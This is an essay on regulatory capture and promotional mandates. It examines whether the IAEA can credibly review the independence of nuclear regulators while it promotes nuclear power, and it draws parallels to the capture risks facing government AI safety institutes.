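# Promotional mandates of international bodies that review regulators

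## Regulators, capture and duties to promote an industry

Some international organisations review national regulators while also having a duty to expand the industry those regulators oversee. The main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its founding Statute requires it to enlarge the use of atomic energy, and it also reviews, when governments ask, whether nuclear regulators are independent of the people who build and run reactors. A promotional mandate is a duty to expand a technology or an industry, set out in a body's founding text or official programme. Whether a reviewer with such a mandate can credibly judge anyone's independence from industry is a practical question in nuclear safety. It may become one in artificial intelligence (AI), where governments have set up public institutes to test advanced systems and the international bodies that might review those institutes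 also promote innovation and wider use of AI.

### Regulatory capture

A regulator or a public testing body suffers regulatory capture when it comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly, as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. Under this definition, anyone alleging capture needs an account of the public interest specific enough that someone could prove it wrong, evidence that policy moved away from that interest, and evidence that the industry acted on purpose and plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that a rule benefits large firms isn't enough, since firms can also benefit from bureaucratic drift, mistakes or good rules.

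Carpenter and Moss accept that this strict standard will miss some real cases, but they think finding capture where there is none is a far more common error. One of their examples is a letter written in 1892 by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, that this supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that the commission would lean further toward the railroads' view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected.

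Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced the agency. They suspect that weak capture is fairly widespread, so asking only whether a regulator is captured is usually unhelpful.

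An outsider will rarely be able to prove intent. What an outsider can do is check whether the usual routes of influence stand open. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, sort the direct ones into four groups:

- Information: firms set the agenda, choose what officials get to know, or bury them in material.
- Incentives: firms offer donations and gifts, make private threats, or hold out the prospect of a later job (the "revolving door").
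- Personal engagement: firms lobby, or use procedure to obstruct.
- Culture: officials and industry people share backgrounds, friends and ideas about who deserves respect.

Firms can also influence policy indirectly, through academics, think tanks and the press. None of this is capture unless it produces a policy against the public interest, and Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is desirable because regulators need the expertise. In 17 interviews in early 2024 with specialists in AI policy, mostly American, agenda-setting came up in 15 and advocacy in 13. Most interviewees did not think that US AI policy was captured at that point. The majority worried about weak regulation or none, whereas in the classic theory of capture incumbents seek heavy rules to keep out rivals.

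Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a harsher view in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* and call for the problem to be treated as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Their count shows that the mechanisms are used often, but it can't show the extent of capture, which they state they did not try to measure.

### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

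A promotional mandate can bias a regulator even if no firm tries to influence it. The standard example is the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the way to commercial nuclear power and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety. According to *Our History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory role, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements so heavy that they would inhibit the industry's growth. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics charged that its rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too lax.

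By 1974 Congress was ready to break up the AEC. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report by the Senate Committee on Government Operations, gives the fullest account of the reasons and cites growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between the agency's two jobs, regulating nuclear power and developing it. Much of the committee's evidence concerns money and staff, and little of it concerns corrupt decisions. In 1969 the AEC had $239 million for regulating and developing civilian reactors, of which $9 million, or just under 4%, was for regulation. By 1974 the share had risen to 14%, $54 million of $386 million, but the number of plants running, under construction, on order or otherwise planned had risen from 104 to 247. The committee described the regulatory division, which had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff, as "weak and undernourished".

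The AEC's commissioners also had little attention to spare for regulation. They spent their time on development, which had many times the money and staff, and left daily regulation to a subordinate director. Regulators relied on the development side for expertise. An office there managed reactor safety research, and outside contractors did the work, mostly in laboratories that the AEC owned. The original bill would have kept a similar arrangement, but the committee rewrote it to give the new regulator its own research staff because it thought the separation would otherwise be incomplete.

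This was not obviously capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because it could have happened without the industry intending it. The body had to divide one budget and one set of leaders between two duties, and the duty to promote got most of both.

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, while promotion went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Both supporters and critics of nuclear power backed the split, which makes sense if an industry benefits from having a regulator people trust. The NRC (2014) has since credited the separation of "the regulator from the promoter" with ensuring credible oversight, though it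 is not a neutral judge of its own founding.

The split addressed one source of pressure but left others. Stein, in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, argues that the NRC has stayed independent of industry but was never independent of politics, because presidents nominate its commissioners and the White House approves its budget. In June 2025 the White House dismissed a commissioner whose term ran to 2029. Greenwald (2026) adds that NRC rules now go through a White House review from which the agency used to be exempt, and that over 400 staff left the agency of roughly 2,800 during 2025, while 63 joined. Both write for groups that want more nuclear power, so their criticism does not come from opposition to it.

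### The international rule and its reviewer

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments drew up between 1992 and 1994 after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, made the separation of promoter and regulator an international obligation. It entered into force in October 1996 and had 80 parties by March 2017. Article 8(2), reprinted in the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2017), obliges each party to take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of its regulator and those of any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. This is looser than what Congress did in 1974, because the article requires separate functions but not separate agencies. It also does not define "effective", so somebody has to judge, case by case, whether a country's arrangement is good enough.

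Under the treaty, the other parties make that judgement. Every three years, each government writes a report on how it meets its obligations, the others send written questions, and all the parties meet to discuss the answers. In this form of peer review, officials from other countries assess a national body. The debates are confidential. Under Article 28, the IAEA provides the secretariat, which mainly convenes and services the meetings and circulates documents.

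A government might want foreigners to review its regulator partly because people at home are badly placed to do it. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* describes how an industry can hold a near-monopoly on expertise, with most of the people who understand a subject tied to the companies in it. In a small technical field, the only locals competent to assess the regulator may be its staff's former colleagues and future employers. A domestic reviewer may also feel the same pressure as the regulator when that pressure comes from the government. An official from another country's regulator knows the work and doesn't depend on the local ministry for a career.

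A more self-interested motive is to reassure the public. The IAEA's guide lists public assurance that national arrangements conform to international standards as one of the benefits of joining the Convention. A government with this motive would much prefer a report that finds no serious lack of independence.

Besides serving as secretariat, the IAEA runs the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which organises peer reviews of national nuclear regulators at their countries' request. This is puzzling because governments are required to keep their regulators separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy, yet the IAEA, which arranges the reviews that check this, is itself such a body.

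On a literal reading there is no contradiction. Article 8(2) binds states, and the Convention defines a regulatory body by its legal authority to grant licences. The IAEA licenses no reactors. A regulator can grant or refuse a licence, or suspend one and shut a plant, whereas a reviewer only writes a report, which the host government is free to ignore. This is a reason to worry less about a reviewer's duty to promote the industry. A regulator with that duty can trade safety for growth in a single licensing decision, immediately putting people near the plant at risk. If a reviewer writes a lenient report, nobody's legal powers change. The national regulator can still refuse the licence, and a parliament or a newspaper can still dispute the review.

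This argument has limits. A slightly biased regulator still inspects plants and finds cracked pipes, so the public still benefits. A reviewer produces only a judgement, which is of little use if people have good reason to doubt it. The result is probably worse if they trust it anyway, because a clean report on a weak regulator could then do what Olney expected of the railroad commission, and satisfy the demand for supervision while supplying very little. Also, only some of the AEC's troubles came from its power to license. An organisation that only writes reports can also run short of money for the less favoured duty, or borrow its experts from the promotional side.

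### AI safety institutes

Most of the AI bodies that might one day need such a review are not regulators. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office does some of the same testing but also enforces the EU's AI law.

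AI safety institutes mainly test AI models, giving them tasks that show what they can do, such as whether they can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The institutes also do research, help write technical standards and work with one another, partly through an international network. The British government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its institute's founding document, that developers' own safety research has no common standard of quality, so the public needs evaluations from a body accountable to it. Some institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, and the British one is now the AI Security Institute. Its first public overview of results, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) summarises, covers two years of tests in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and the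 strength of models' safeguards.

Carpenter and Moss define capture in terms of regulation, so an institute with no rules to weaken can't be captured in their narrow sense, but the broader sense fits well enough. Developers have an interest in which dangers an institute tests for, how it words the results, and whether it publishes them before or after a product goes on sale. Governments rely on those results when they decide whether to regulate. A captured institute would serve as the information route in Wei and colleagues' scheme, and its findings would carry the state's name.

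Two dependencies make this a practical worry, one of which is access. Araujo and colleagues report that the British and American institutes obtained models before release through voluntary cooperation with the leading companies. They describe fears that this closeness gives officials bad incentives and that a comfortable voluntary arrangement weakens support for binding rules. A nuclear inspector can rely on a licensing law, but when access is voluntary, a company that dislikes one report can delay access to its next model, possibly without anyone outside finding out.

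The other capture risk comes from staff. The AI Security Institute tells prospective recruits that it has over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to top models. These are strengths, and an institute probably couldn't do the job without them, but a reviewer looking for a revolving door would also note them first. *Law Proofing the Future (2026)* lists rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and concentrated resources as the conditions that make an industry prone to capture, and AI has all of them.

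It isn't clear that regulatory powers would help. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes can work closely with companies more safely if other agencies hold the power to regulate, but they also see a case for keeping expertise and authority in one place. The Senate committee's remedy in 1974 was to give the regulator its own research staff. That would only partly help an institute, which can hire scientists and buy computing power but must still test something the developer owns.

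The institutes are also close to the parts of their own governments that promote the industry. The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Japan placed its institute under a Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. Neither arrangement breaches Article 8(2), which covers only nuclear regulators. But a reviewer who applied the rule to AI would have to ask how each government separates its testers from the officials whose job is to help the industry grow.

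## The IAEA's duty to expand atomic energy and the dispute over its effects

Article II of the IAEA Statute gives the organisation two objectives. It must seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and it must ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. Preventing accidents is not one of these objectives, and safety appears instead in Article III, which lists what the IAEA "is authorized" to do. The sixth item allows it to set standards that protect health and minimise danger to life and property. The IAEA applies these standards to its own operations and to projects that use materials or services it has supplied. It can apply them to a country's other nuclear activities, including ordinary power reactors, only if the government asks.

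The IAEA's Statute places promotion above safety, because promotion is the organisation's purpose and safety is a power it may use, mostly when states invite it to. Article II could reasonably be read as already implying safety, since a reactor accident contributes nothing to health or prosperity. Even then, safety matters as a means of helping atomic energy contribute more to them.

Article VII of the Statute protects staff from outside pressure. It forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone outside the IAEA, and member states promise not to try to influence them. These rules cover pressure from a minister or a reactor company, but not pressure that comes from the IAEA's own purpose.

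### The bargain of the 1950s

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, mainly to slow the nuclear arms race. David Fischer, an official who had helped negotiate the Statute, recalls in his essay *Looking back* that the United States and the Soviet Union were to give up so much bomb material that neither could launch a surprise knock-out attack. By 1957 none of Eisenhower's four main tasks for the new body, including this one, was likely to be achieved soon, and the promise of civilian technology became much more important.

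Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) had both worked on the American side of the negotiations over the IAEA. In *Atoms for Peace*, written just before it opened, they said that it "combines two functions", a positive one of spreading the benefits of atomic energy and a negative one of keeping its assistance out of weapons programmes. They also expected members to join for very different reasons. A few states already produced bomb-grade material and would need no help. Some had uranium or technical skill, but most had neither, so they would receive much more than they gave.

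The bargain was therefore between promotion and military control. Safety was a smaller matter, and the drafters were not designing a reviewer of national regulators. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), writes that in the early years the safety of nuclear plants seldom concerned developing countries directly. Most also had little interest in safeguards, the inspections and accounts used to check whether nuclear material has gone into weapons, and a few were openly hostile to them.

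The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required many more inspections, and the safeguards budget rose from about $1.3 million that year to $4.8 million in 1975. Developing countries had the votes to block the increase. According to Fischer, they accepted it only in return for matching growth in technical cooperation, the programme that gives members training, equipment and expert help. Hibbs (2017), in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, reports that some participants thought the compromise cynical, but it has lasted. In February 2026 the developing countries' bloc, G-77 and China (2026), again asked for a budget that balances "promotional and non-promotional activities" and asked the staff to give more attention to the promotional ones.

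No comparable treaty has ever backed the IAEA's safety power. Hibbs writes that people in the 1950s expected the IAEA to inspect plants for safety much as it would for safeguards, but that the agency gave up this aim in the 1970s. Its governing Board has never agreed to make the safety standards binding. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, IAEA staff proposed that states formally commit to hosting safety reviews, but powerful states defeated the proposal.

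### Where promotion and safety sit

The IAEA has six departments, which all report to one Director General. The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of a General Conference of all members. The Department of Nuclear Energy supports existing power programmes and helps countries plan new ones. The Department of Nuclear Safety and Security writes the safety standards and runs reviews of regulators. The other four departments handle technical cooperation, safeguards, management, and the use of nuclear techniques in fields such as medicine and farming.

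*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), which the IAEA publishes, divides the regular operating budget for 2026 as follows:

| Programme | Budget for 2026 (€ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | 47.7 | 11% |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 48.5 | 11% |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 10% |
| Verification (safeguards) | 171.4 | 39% |
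| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 22% |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 7% |
| Total | 436.1 | 100% |

The IAEA gives safety and security 47% of its combined budget for safety, security and nuclear power. By contrast, the US Atomic Energy Commission gave regulation less than 4% of its money for civilian reactors in 1969. The IAEA's share for safety and security is lower if promotion includes nuclear techniques and technical cooperation as well as nuclear power. Those three budget lines total €127.3 million, three times the safety budget, and the IAEA expects another €129.1 million for technical cooperation projects outside the regular budget.

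But much of that wider spending has little to do with reactors. It pays for things like cancer treatment, pest control and water management, and some of it pays for safety. By Fischer's figures, $11.9 million of technical cooperation went to safety and waste in 1996, compared with $2.3 million for nuclear power. Even if a country is grateful to the IAEA for help with radiotherapy, that gives a safety reviewer no obvious reason to be lenient with its reactor regulator.

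Nuclear power now has a larger line in the IAEA's regular budget than safety. In 1996, nuclear power and comparisons with other energy sources took about $8.3 million, while safety and waste took $21.1 million. The change is partly because the current nuclear power line also covers the fuel cycle and nuclear science. A closer comparison is with 2012, when the same programme had €33.7 million and safeguards had €128.7 million. Without adjusting for inflation, the nuclear power programme has since grown somewhat faster than safeguards, by about 42% compared with 33%.

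### The case against the double role

The IAEA promotes nuclear power, but it doesn't license or regulate anyone's reactors. A column in Independent Australia is therefore half wrong when it makes the popular charge that the agency has had a conflict of interest from the start because it both promotes nuclear power and regulates the industry. A better version of the charge starts with the people who run the agency.

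In *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog*, an academic study of the whole IAEA, Trevor Findlay (2012) describes the agency's condition as "statutory schizophrenia". Directors General have to sound enthusiastic about nuclear power for any country that wants it, even when they doubt that it is wise, while also warning of catastrophe if safety slips. Yukiya Amano, who became Director General in 2009, had to keep promoting nuclear energy after Fukushima while his own country, Japan, was reconsidering it.

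The IAEA's safety staff work for the same Director General as the staff who promote atomic energy. Officials usually know what their leader is trying to achieve and which findings would make it harder, so the worry is that a reviewer can choose milder words without being asked to.

Later careers raise a related concern. SourceWatch's *International Atomic Energy Agency*, a page on a campaigning wiki, notes that Hans Blix, Director General from 1981 to 1997, went on to chair a council of advisers at the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. A former US ambassador to the IAEA became that association's head. Two cases prove little, but a reviewer would ask about similar moves from a national regulator to the industry it oversees.

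The IAEA's members may matter more than its staff. Hibbs calls technical cooperation the primary reason that the great majority of states belong to the agency, so the states that most want nuclear technology hold a majority in the General Conference. The Statute also reserves at least ten of the Board's 35 seats for the countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". An adverse finding about a major nuclear power's regulator would embarrass a government that helps to choose and supervise the Director General.

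Safety reviews also have a promotional use. According to Hibbs, Western governments whose companies sell reactors now routinely urge countries new to nuclear power to host IAEA reviews, sometimes before the first plant is finished. He suggests that if a state refused, its people might think it had something to hide. A favorable report can therefore help to sell a plant. This would be harmless if the report were accurate, but it gives several parties a reason to want a favorable one.

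In October 2012 Will Dalrymple, editor of the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International and not an opponent of nuclear power, argued that the IAEA should keep politics, diplomacy and international development and leave its other work to organisations with other mandates. He thought an organisation that negotiates consensus among governments cannot easily be independent and critical in technical work. He noted that the IAEA's 2007 review of Japan had been quite positive, while inquiries after Fukushima blamed major problems in Japanese regulation. He also cited a claim in a Greenpeace report that the IAEA had followed the Japanese government's line on radiation in a village near the plant instead of its own measurements. He did not vouch for that claim, and his argument did not depend on it.

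Dalrymple's argument is good, but it is more about the conflict between diplomacy and criticism than about promotion. A body with no duty to promote anything would face the same conflict if it depended on governments' goodwill. His remedy could also make matters worse, because he suggests that the technical work might pass to organisations including industry associations, which would bring reviewers much closer to the companies than they are now.

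### The defence by Fischer and Findlay

Fischer, who gives the fullest reply, argues that promotion and regulation mostly don't conflict, because no one can spread nuclear power for long without safety. He holds that safe operation is profitable and that the industry's survival depends on it. He adds that most of the IAEA's promotion has concerned radiation and isotopes. He describes its advice on power plants as cautious from the start, and sums it up as telling governments to assess their needs, train staff, prepare the law and wait before investing. He insists that the agency's staff have never weakened their approach to safety out of concern for the industry's interests or costs.

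He thinks critics should blame governments. The staff were ready to be much more intrusive, but member states tightly restricted their funding and operations, and moving responsibilities between organisations would not change that.

History supports him on this. After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, Director General Sigvard Eklund proposed binding international agreements on reporting accidents and helping affected countries, but the Board preferred guidelines. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the world did not learn of it for two days. Together with the refusal of binding standards and the defeat of compulsory reviews after Fukushima, this history is decent evidence that the IAEA's staff have often wanted more safety oversight than its members would allow.

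Because governments keep tight control over the IAEA, removing promotion from its Statute might change less than critics hope. Promotion could still be harmful, though, since governments may keep that control partly because they want their nuclear industries to grow.

Fischer's claim about the attitudes of staff has weaker support. He writes that those who know the IAEA well know that the doubts are misplaced, so everyone else has to take an insider's word for it. Fischer worked there from 1957 to 1981 and advised two Directors General afterwards, and the IAEA shared the cost of his book, although it states that the views are his own. His main example of toughness is North Korea, where inspectors pressed so hard that the government compared them to policemen searching a suspect's house. Those inspectors were doing safeguards work, which, as Hibbs explains, rests on legal obligations that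 give the staff considerable autonomy. A safety review takes place at a government's invitation, so firmness in North Korea is fairly weak evidence of how such a review would go.

Fischer's book also contains evidence on the other side. In 1970 the IAEA and the US Atomic Energy Commission held a symposium on the environmental effects of nuclear power, which concluded that the industry's careful designs had kept the public's radiation dose trivial. Fischer thinks this may have been correct at the time but finds it complacent. In 1980, a year after Three Mile Island and less than six years before Chernobyl, an IAEA conference of about 700 specialists in Stockholm found "no factors related to safety that limit the use and development of nuclear power". Nobody has to have suppressed anything to reach such conclusions, because people whose work is to expand a technology may expect it to be safe.

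Findlay, a former Australian diplomat who spent over two years on his study, is an outsider to the IAEA but reaches much the same conclusion as Fischer. He thinks the agency has generally balanced its two roles judiciously. His account of staff conduct isn't independent of Fischer's, because he quotes Fischer's assurance about it. But he also gives four reasons for his view that anyone can check.

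The first is that separate departments handle nuclear energy, safety and safeguards. People usually criticise the IAEA for the barriers between them, but Findlay thinks these may have kept safety from becoming subordinate to promotion. They probably do help, because an official who writes safety standards doesn't also have to meet a target for new reactors. But the Atomic Energy Commission also had a separate regulatory division, and the Senate committee that examined it in 1974 found that division weak, partly because it shared its leaders with the promotional side. The IAEA's departments also share one head. In the current budget document, Director General Rafael Grossi promises to strengthen cooperation across departments. He cites as successes a platform on small modular reactors and an initiative to harmonise and standardise nuclear work. This may be sensible management, but it weakens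 the barriers that Findlay thinks may have protected safety.

Findlay's next reason is that governments, not companies, control the IAEA. Diplomats dominate its governing bodies, and the industry's views mostly reach it through them. By Fischer's count, 20 of the 35 governors on the 1995–96 Board were ambassadors, and only ten came from national atomic energy authorities. Government control protects the IAEA against capture by firms, but much less against promotion, because many of these governments own reactors or help their companies to export them. Findlay quotes Greg Schulte, a former US ambassador to the IAEA, who credited a group of "Friends of Nuclear Energy" (China, France, India, Russia and the United States) with getting the IAEA back into helping countries that wanted nuclear power. Some members oppose nuclear power, including Ireland, New Zealand and Austria, the host country,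 but Findlay doubts that they have much influence.

The third reason is sober forecasting, though the IAEA's record on this is mixed. Findlay accepts that the agency was too optimistic in 1974, when it projected a potential demand for 140 nuclear plants in developing countries. Companies built only a handful. The agency later became more careful and began to publish high and low estimates. Even so, it claimed on its website in July 2009 that 60 countries were considering nuclear power. A research project that Findlay led found that about half that number had serious intentions, and by 2012 he put the number at fewer than a dozen.

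Findlay's last reason seems to me the most persuasive, although it is hard to measure. The IAEA publishes long documents setting out everything a country needs before it builds a reactor, including laws, trained people, a regulator and a great deal of money. Findlay is sure that these documents have deterred some governments and made others think harder. He names several countries that dropped their plans, but they did so after Fukushima, which is an obvious alternative explanation. Hibbs, who did not work for the IAEA, offers direct evidence, though only one anecdote. He attended an IAEA seminar for newcomers in 2006, and the head of an East African delegation told him beforehand that his country wanted a reactor in ten years. After four days of briefings, the same man said it would need thirty.

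Neither side has evidence that settles whether promotion affected safety judgements. Fischer and Findlay cannot show that it never did, and Dalrymple, on the critics' side, offers no case in which someone softened a finding to help the industry grow.

### Advocacy since 2020

Both books describe IAEA leaders who spoke with some restraint. In 2009, his last year as Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "I never preach on behalf of nuclear energy." Findlay, who quotes the interview, reports that ElBaradei called nuclear power a sovereign decision on which the IAEA supplied information. ElBaradei also avoided the phrase "nuclear renaissance", because many of the countries then expressing interest had been talking about reactors for 20 years.

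World Nuclear News' *IAEA's presence is expanding, says Grossi* (2021) reports a speech that Grossi, who took office in December 2019, gave to a forum run by two industry associations. He said there had been "a change in approach" and that the IAEA would claim a seat at international climate talks, from which the nuclear sector had been largely excluded. He said the World Nuclear Association's role was clearly promotional, whereas IAEA staff were not industrialists and were "not selling anything". But he also told the forum that new reactor designs would lack "marketability" without safety standards, and that the IAEA was working on this with both countries and vendors. Fischer had made a similar point about safety and profit, but Grossi made it as head of the IAEA, to the people selling the reactors.

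The advocacy has grown since then. At the climate conference in Dubai in December 2023, 22 countries pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Grossi said there that the world could reach net zero emissions by then only with "swift, sustained and significant investment in nuclear energy". In March 2024 the IAEA and the Belgian government hosted what they billed as the first summit of its kind, in Brussels, to highlight what nuclear energy could do for the climate, energy security and growth. In June 2025 the IAEA signed an agreement with the World Bank to cooperate on nuclear energy in developing countries.

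At the General Conference later that year, Grossi named three "keys to unlocking global nuclear capacity": supporting newcomers, adapting regulation and making financing possible. He said the IAEA was "working full steam ahead" on all of them, as Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* reports. He counted nearly 40 countries at some stage between first studies and construction, and more than 20 others exploring the option. The total is about 60, the same figure the IAEA's website gave in 2009. Interest may well be more serious now, but a forecast would need to consider how many of the 60 have money and a site.

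The remark about regulation bears most directly on the IAEA's role as a reviewer. It has an innocent meaning, since most countries wrote their rules for large reactors and a regulator can change its procedures for small ones without accepting more risk. But Grossi presented such changes as a way to build more capacity, and the IAEA also sends teams to check that regulators are free from pressure by anyone who promotes nuclear power. The speech might not help a regulator who is resisting a minister's demand for faster licensing.

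Shortly before the Brussels summit, the anti-nuclear campaigner Linda Pentz Gunter argued in CounterPunch's *The IAEA Cannot Both Police Proliferation and Promote Nuclear Power* that the agency's two roles are incompatible. Much of her article is about weapons and whether reactors are too slow and expensive to help the climate. It gives no example of a safety review that promotion distorted, but it usefully sets Grossi's advocacy beside his repeated warnings about the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine. He told the UN Security Council in 2022 that the combatants there were playing with fire.

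Those warnings have continued. In a statement to the Board issued in June 2026, Grossi described a drone strike that had damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates and left the plant needing backup diesel power. Promoting nuclear energy hasn't stopped him from giving such warnings or from annoying powerful governments. But in these cases the danger came from armies. Grossi has said of Ukraine that the problem is the war and not nuclear energy, so such warnings do fairly little to weaken the case for new reactors. It would be more awkward to tell a government with a large building programme that its regulator is too close to the industry.

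None of this breaches the Statute. Grossi is doing what Article II requires, and ElBaradei arguably read the duty narrowly. This weakens the defence, because part of the restraint that Findlay admired depended on who held the office. The separate departments, the control by governments and the demanding entry requirements remain, but a government that hosts a review today invites an organisation whose leader has publicly committed it to expanding nuclear capacity. The organisation's assurance that this makes no difference to the reviewers is less credible than it was in 1997.

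## How an IAEA review judges a regulator's independence, and where bias could enter

In an IRRS mission, the host government and the IAEA's staff each make some of the decisions, and senior officials from other countries' regulators make most of the findings. The IAEA's duty to promote atomic energy can bias a report only through decisions that its staff make or influence. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) set the current procedure, and the IAEA's web page *IRRS home* explains it step by step.

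### The written standard of independence

When the IRRS began in 2006, teams judged independence against paragraph 2.2 of GS-R-1, a set of IAEA safety requirements for governments and regulators. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) reprints the paragraph. A regulator had to be "effectively independent of organizations or bodies charged with the promotion of nuclear technologies", and of those responsible for facilities, so that it could judge and enforce "without pressure from interests that may conflict with safety". The regulator also needed enough authority, staff and money, and could have no other duty that might conflict with regulating safety.

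The IAEA replaced GS-R-1 in 2010 with GSR Part 1, which it revised in 2016. Under Requirement 4, governments must ensure that the regulator is "effectively independent in its safety related decision making" and has "functional separation from entities having responsibilities or interests that could unduly influence its decision ...".

The newer wording is broader because it also covers a finance ministry or regional government that never promoted nuclear power but badly wants a plant to open. It also leaves more to the reviewers' judgment, since they have to decide which influence is undue. Under the older wording, anyone could look up whether the law put a regulator under a body charged with promotion. Both versions contain the word "effectively", so a regulator inside a promoting ministry can pass if the team believes the regulator makes its own decisions. Either version gives a team plenty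 of room to be lenient, for whatever reason.

Neither text applies to the IAEA as a reviewer of states. In autumn 2024, the IAEA had an IRRS team review its small internal regulator, which oversees radiation work at its laboratories. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024), the team advised the IAEA to consider formalising the arrangements that keep this regulator independent. The team did not review the office that organises reviews of countries.

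### Request and scope

To start a mission, a government sends a formal request to the head of the IAEA's safety department, usually two or three years in advance. The IAEA can also prompt a request by recommending a review to a state and enclosing a draft proposal. But EU law requires member states to undergo a peer review every ten years, and NucNet's *The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* reports that the IRRS has become their preferred way to comply.

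Elsewhere, a government that expects a bad report can choose not to request a review. That gives any reviewer a reason to be lenient, whatever its mandate. A duty to promote nuclear power could, however, change which states the IAEA prompts to request a review. An organisation that wants more reactors might press countries about to build one and leave others alone. It would be hard to tell whether that pattern showed bias, though, because a weak regulator does the most harm in a country about to build its first reactor.

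The IAEA and the host then agree on the scope. The IRRS has twelve modules. The first four cover the national framework, including the government's responsibilities, and the next five cover the regulator's core work, such as licensing and inspection. A full mission includes the first ten modules and some policy discussions. A state that wants to leave out an agency or a type of facility should justify the omission, and then receives a limited review.

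The United States has recently shown how much a host can decide at this stage. Mirela Gavrilas, then the senior staff official of the NRC, set out the choices for its commissioners in *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation* (2024). They included a review of everything, of reactors, or of radioactive materials only, and no review at all. The host's choice has limits, though. NRC staff had also considered a review of new technologies alone, but the IAEA told them it could not support one. Gavrilas recommended the materials review. She warned that, with licensing work growing, diverting staff to a mission that included reactors in the next few years could be "an unacceptable risk to the reputation of the agency".

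The commissioners agreed. In his vote on *SECY-24-0076* (2025), NRC chairman David Wright pointed to the increasing pace of licensing and wrote that "now is not the right time to include reactors". The commissioners directed staff to send the request three years later, in November 2028, in a decision that NRC secretary Carrie Safford recorded in *Staff Requirements* (2025). An IRRS team last reviewed American reactor regulation in 2010, with a follow-up in 2014.

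A period of fast licensing is when an outsider would most want to know whether a regulator is under pressure. A materials review will still touch on this, since Gavrilas notes that every host must evaluate the core modules whatever the scope. But the team will see few of the decisions in which reactor builders have the most at stake. The host chose this scope for reasons of workload and reputation, and would have made the same request of a reviewer with no promotional mandate, so the IAEA's mandate does not explain the limited coverage.

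### Self-assessment, preparation and the choice of team

Before an IAEA team visits, the host regulator assesses itself by answering the agency's questionnaires, attaching evidence, and drafting a plan to fix the weaknesses it finds. This usually takes more than nine months. The team receives the material two months before the mission, so its first account of the regulator comes from the regulator itself. Hosts also prepare their staff. Gavrilas proposed "issue papers" on points where American rules differ from IAEA standards, partly to help staff give "a focused and consistent message for interviews". Such preparation is sensible, but unrehearsed answers would better show a reviewer whether officials feel pressure.

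Six to nine months before a review, the team leader and an IAEA official meet the host to settle the terms of reference. For the 2007 mission to Japan, five reviewers spent four days in Tokyo in February and discussed whom the full team should meet in June to have "sufficient contact with reality". The candidates included the ministry and the energy agency that promoted nuclear power, plant operators, local governments and non-governmental organisations. The regulator and the team agreed the final list together. The IAEA's summary of the visits that followed lists a power station, several official bodies and industry representatives, but no local government or campaign group. People outside the system are often the ones willing to complain about a regulator, so their absence probably matters more when judging independence than when judging, say, inspection technique.

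The team typically has 12 to 21 members. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* reports that the team that reviewed China had 20 senior specialists from 17 countries, plus four IAEA staff. The IAEA recruits members in consultation with the host, which is meant to avoid conflicts of interest. At least half the members should have taken part in a mission before, as reviewers or hosts. The host pays the team's travel costs.

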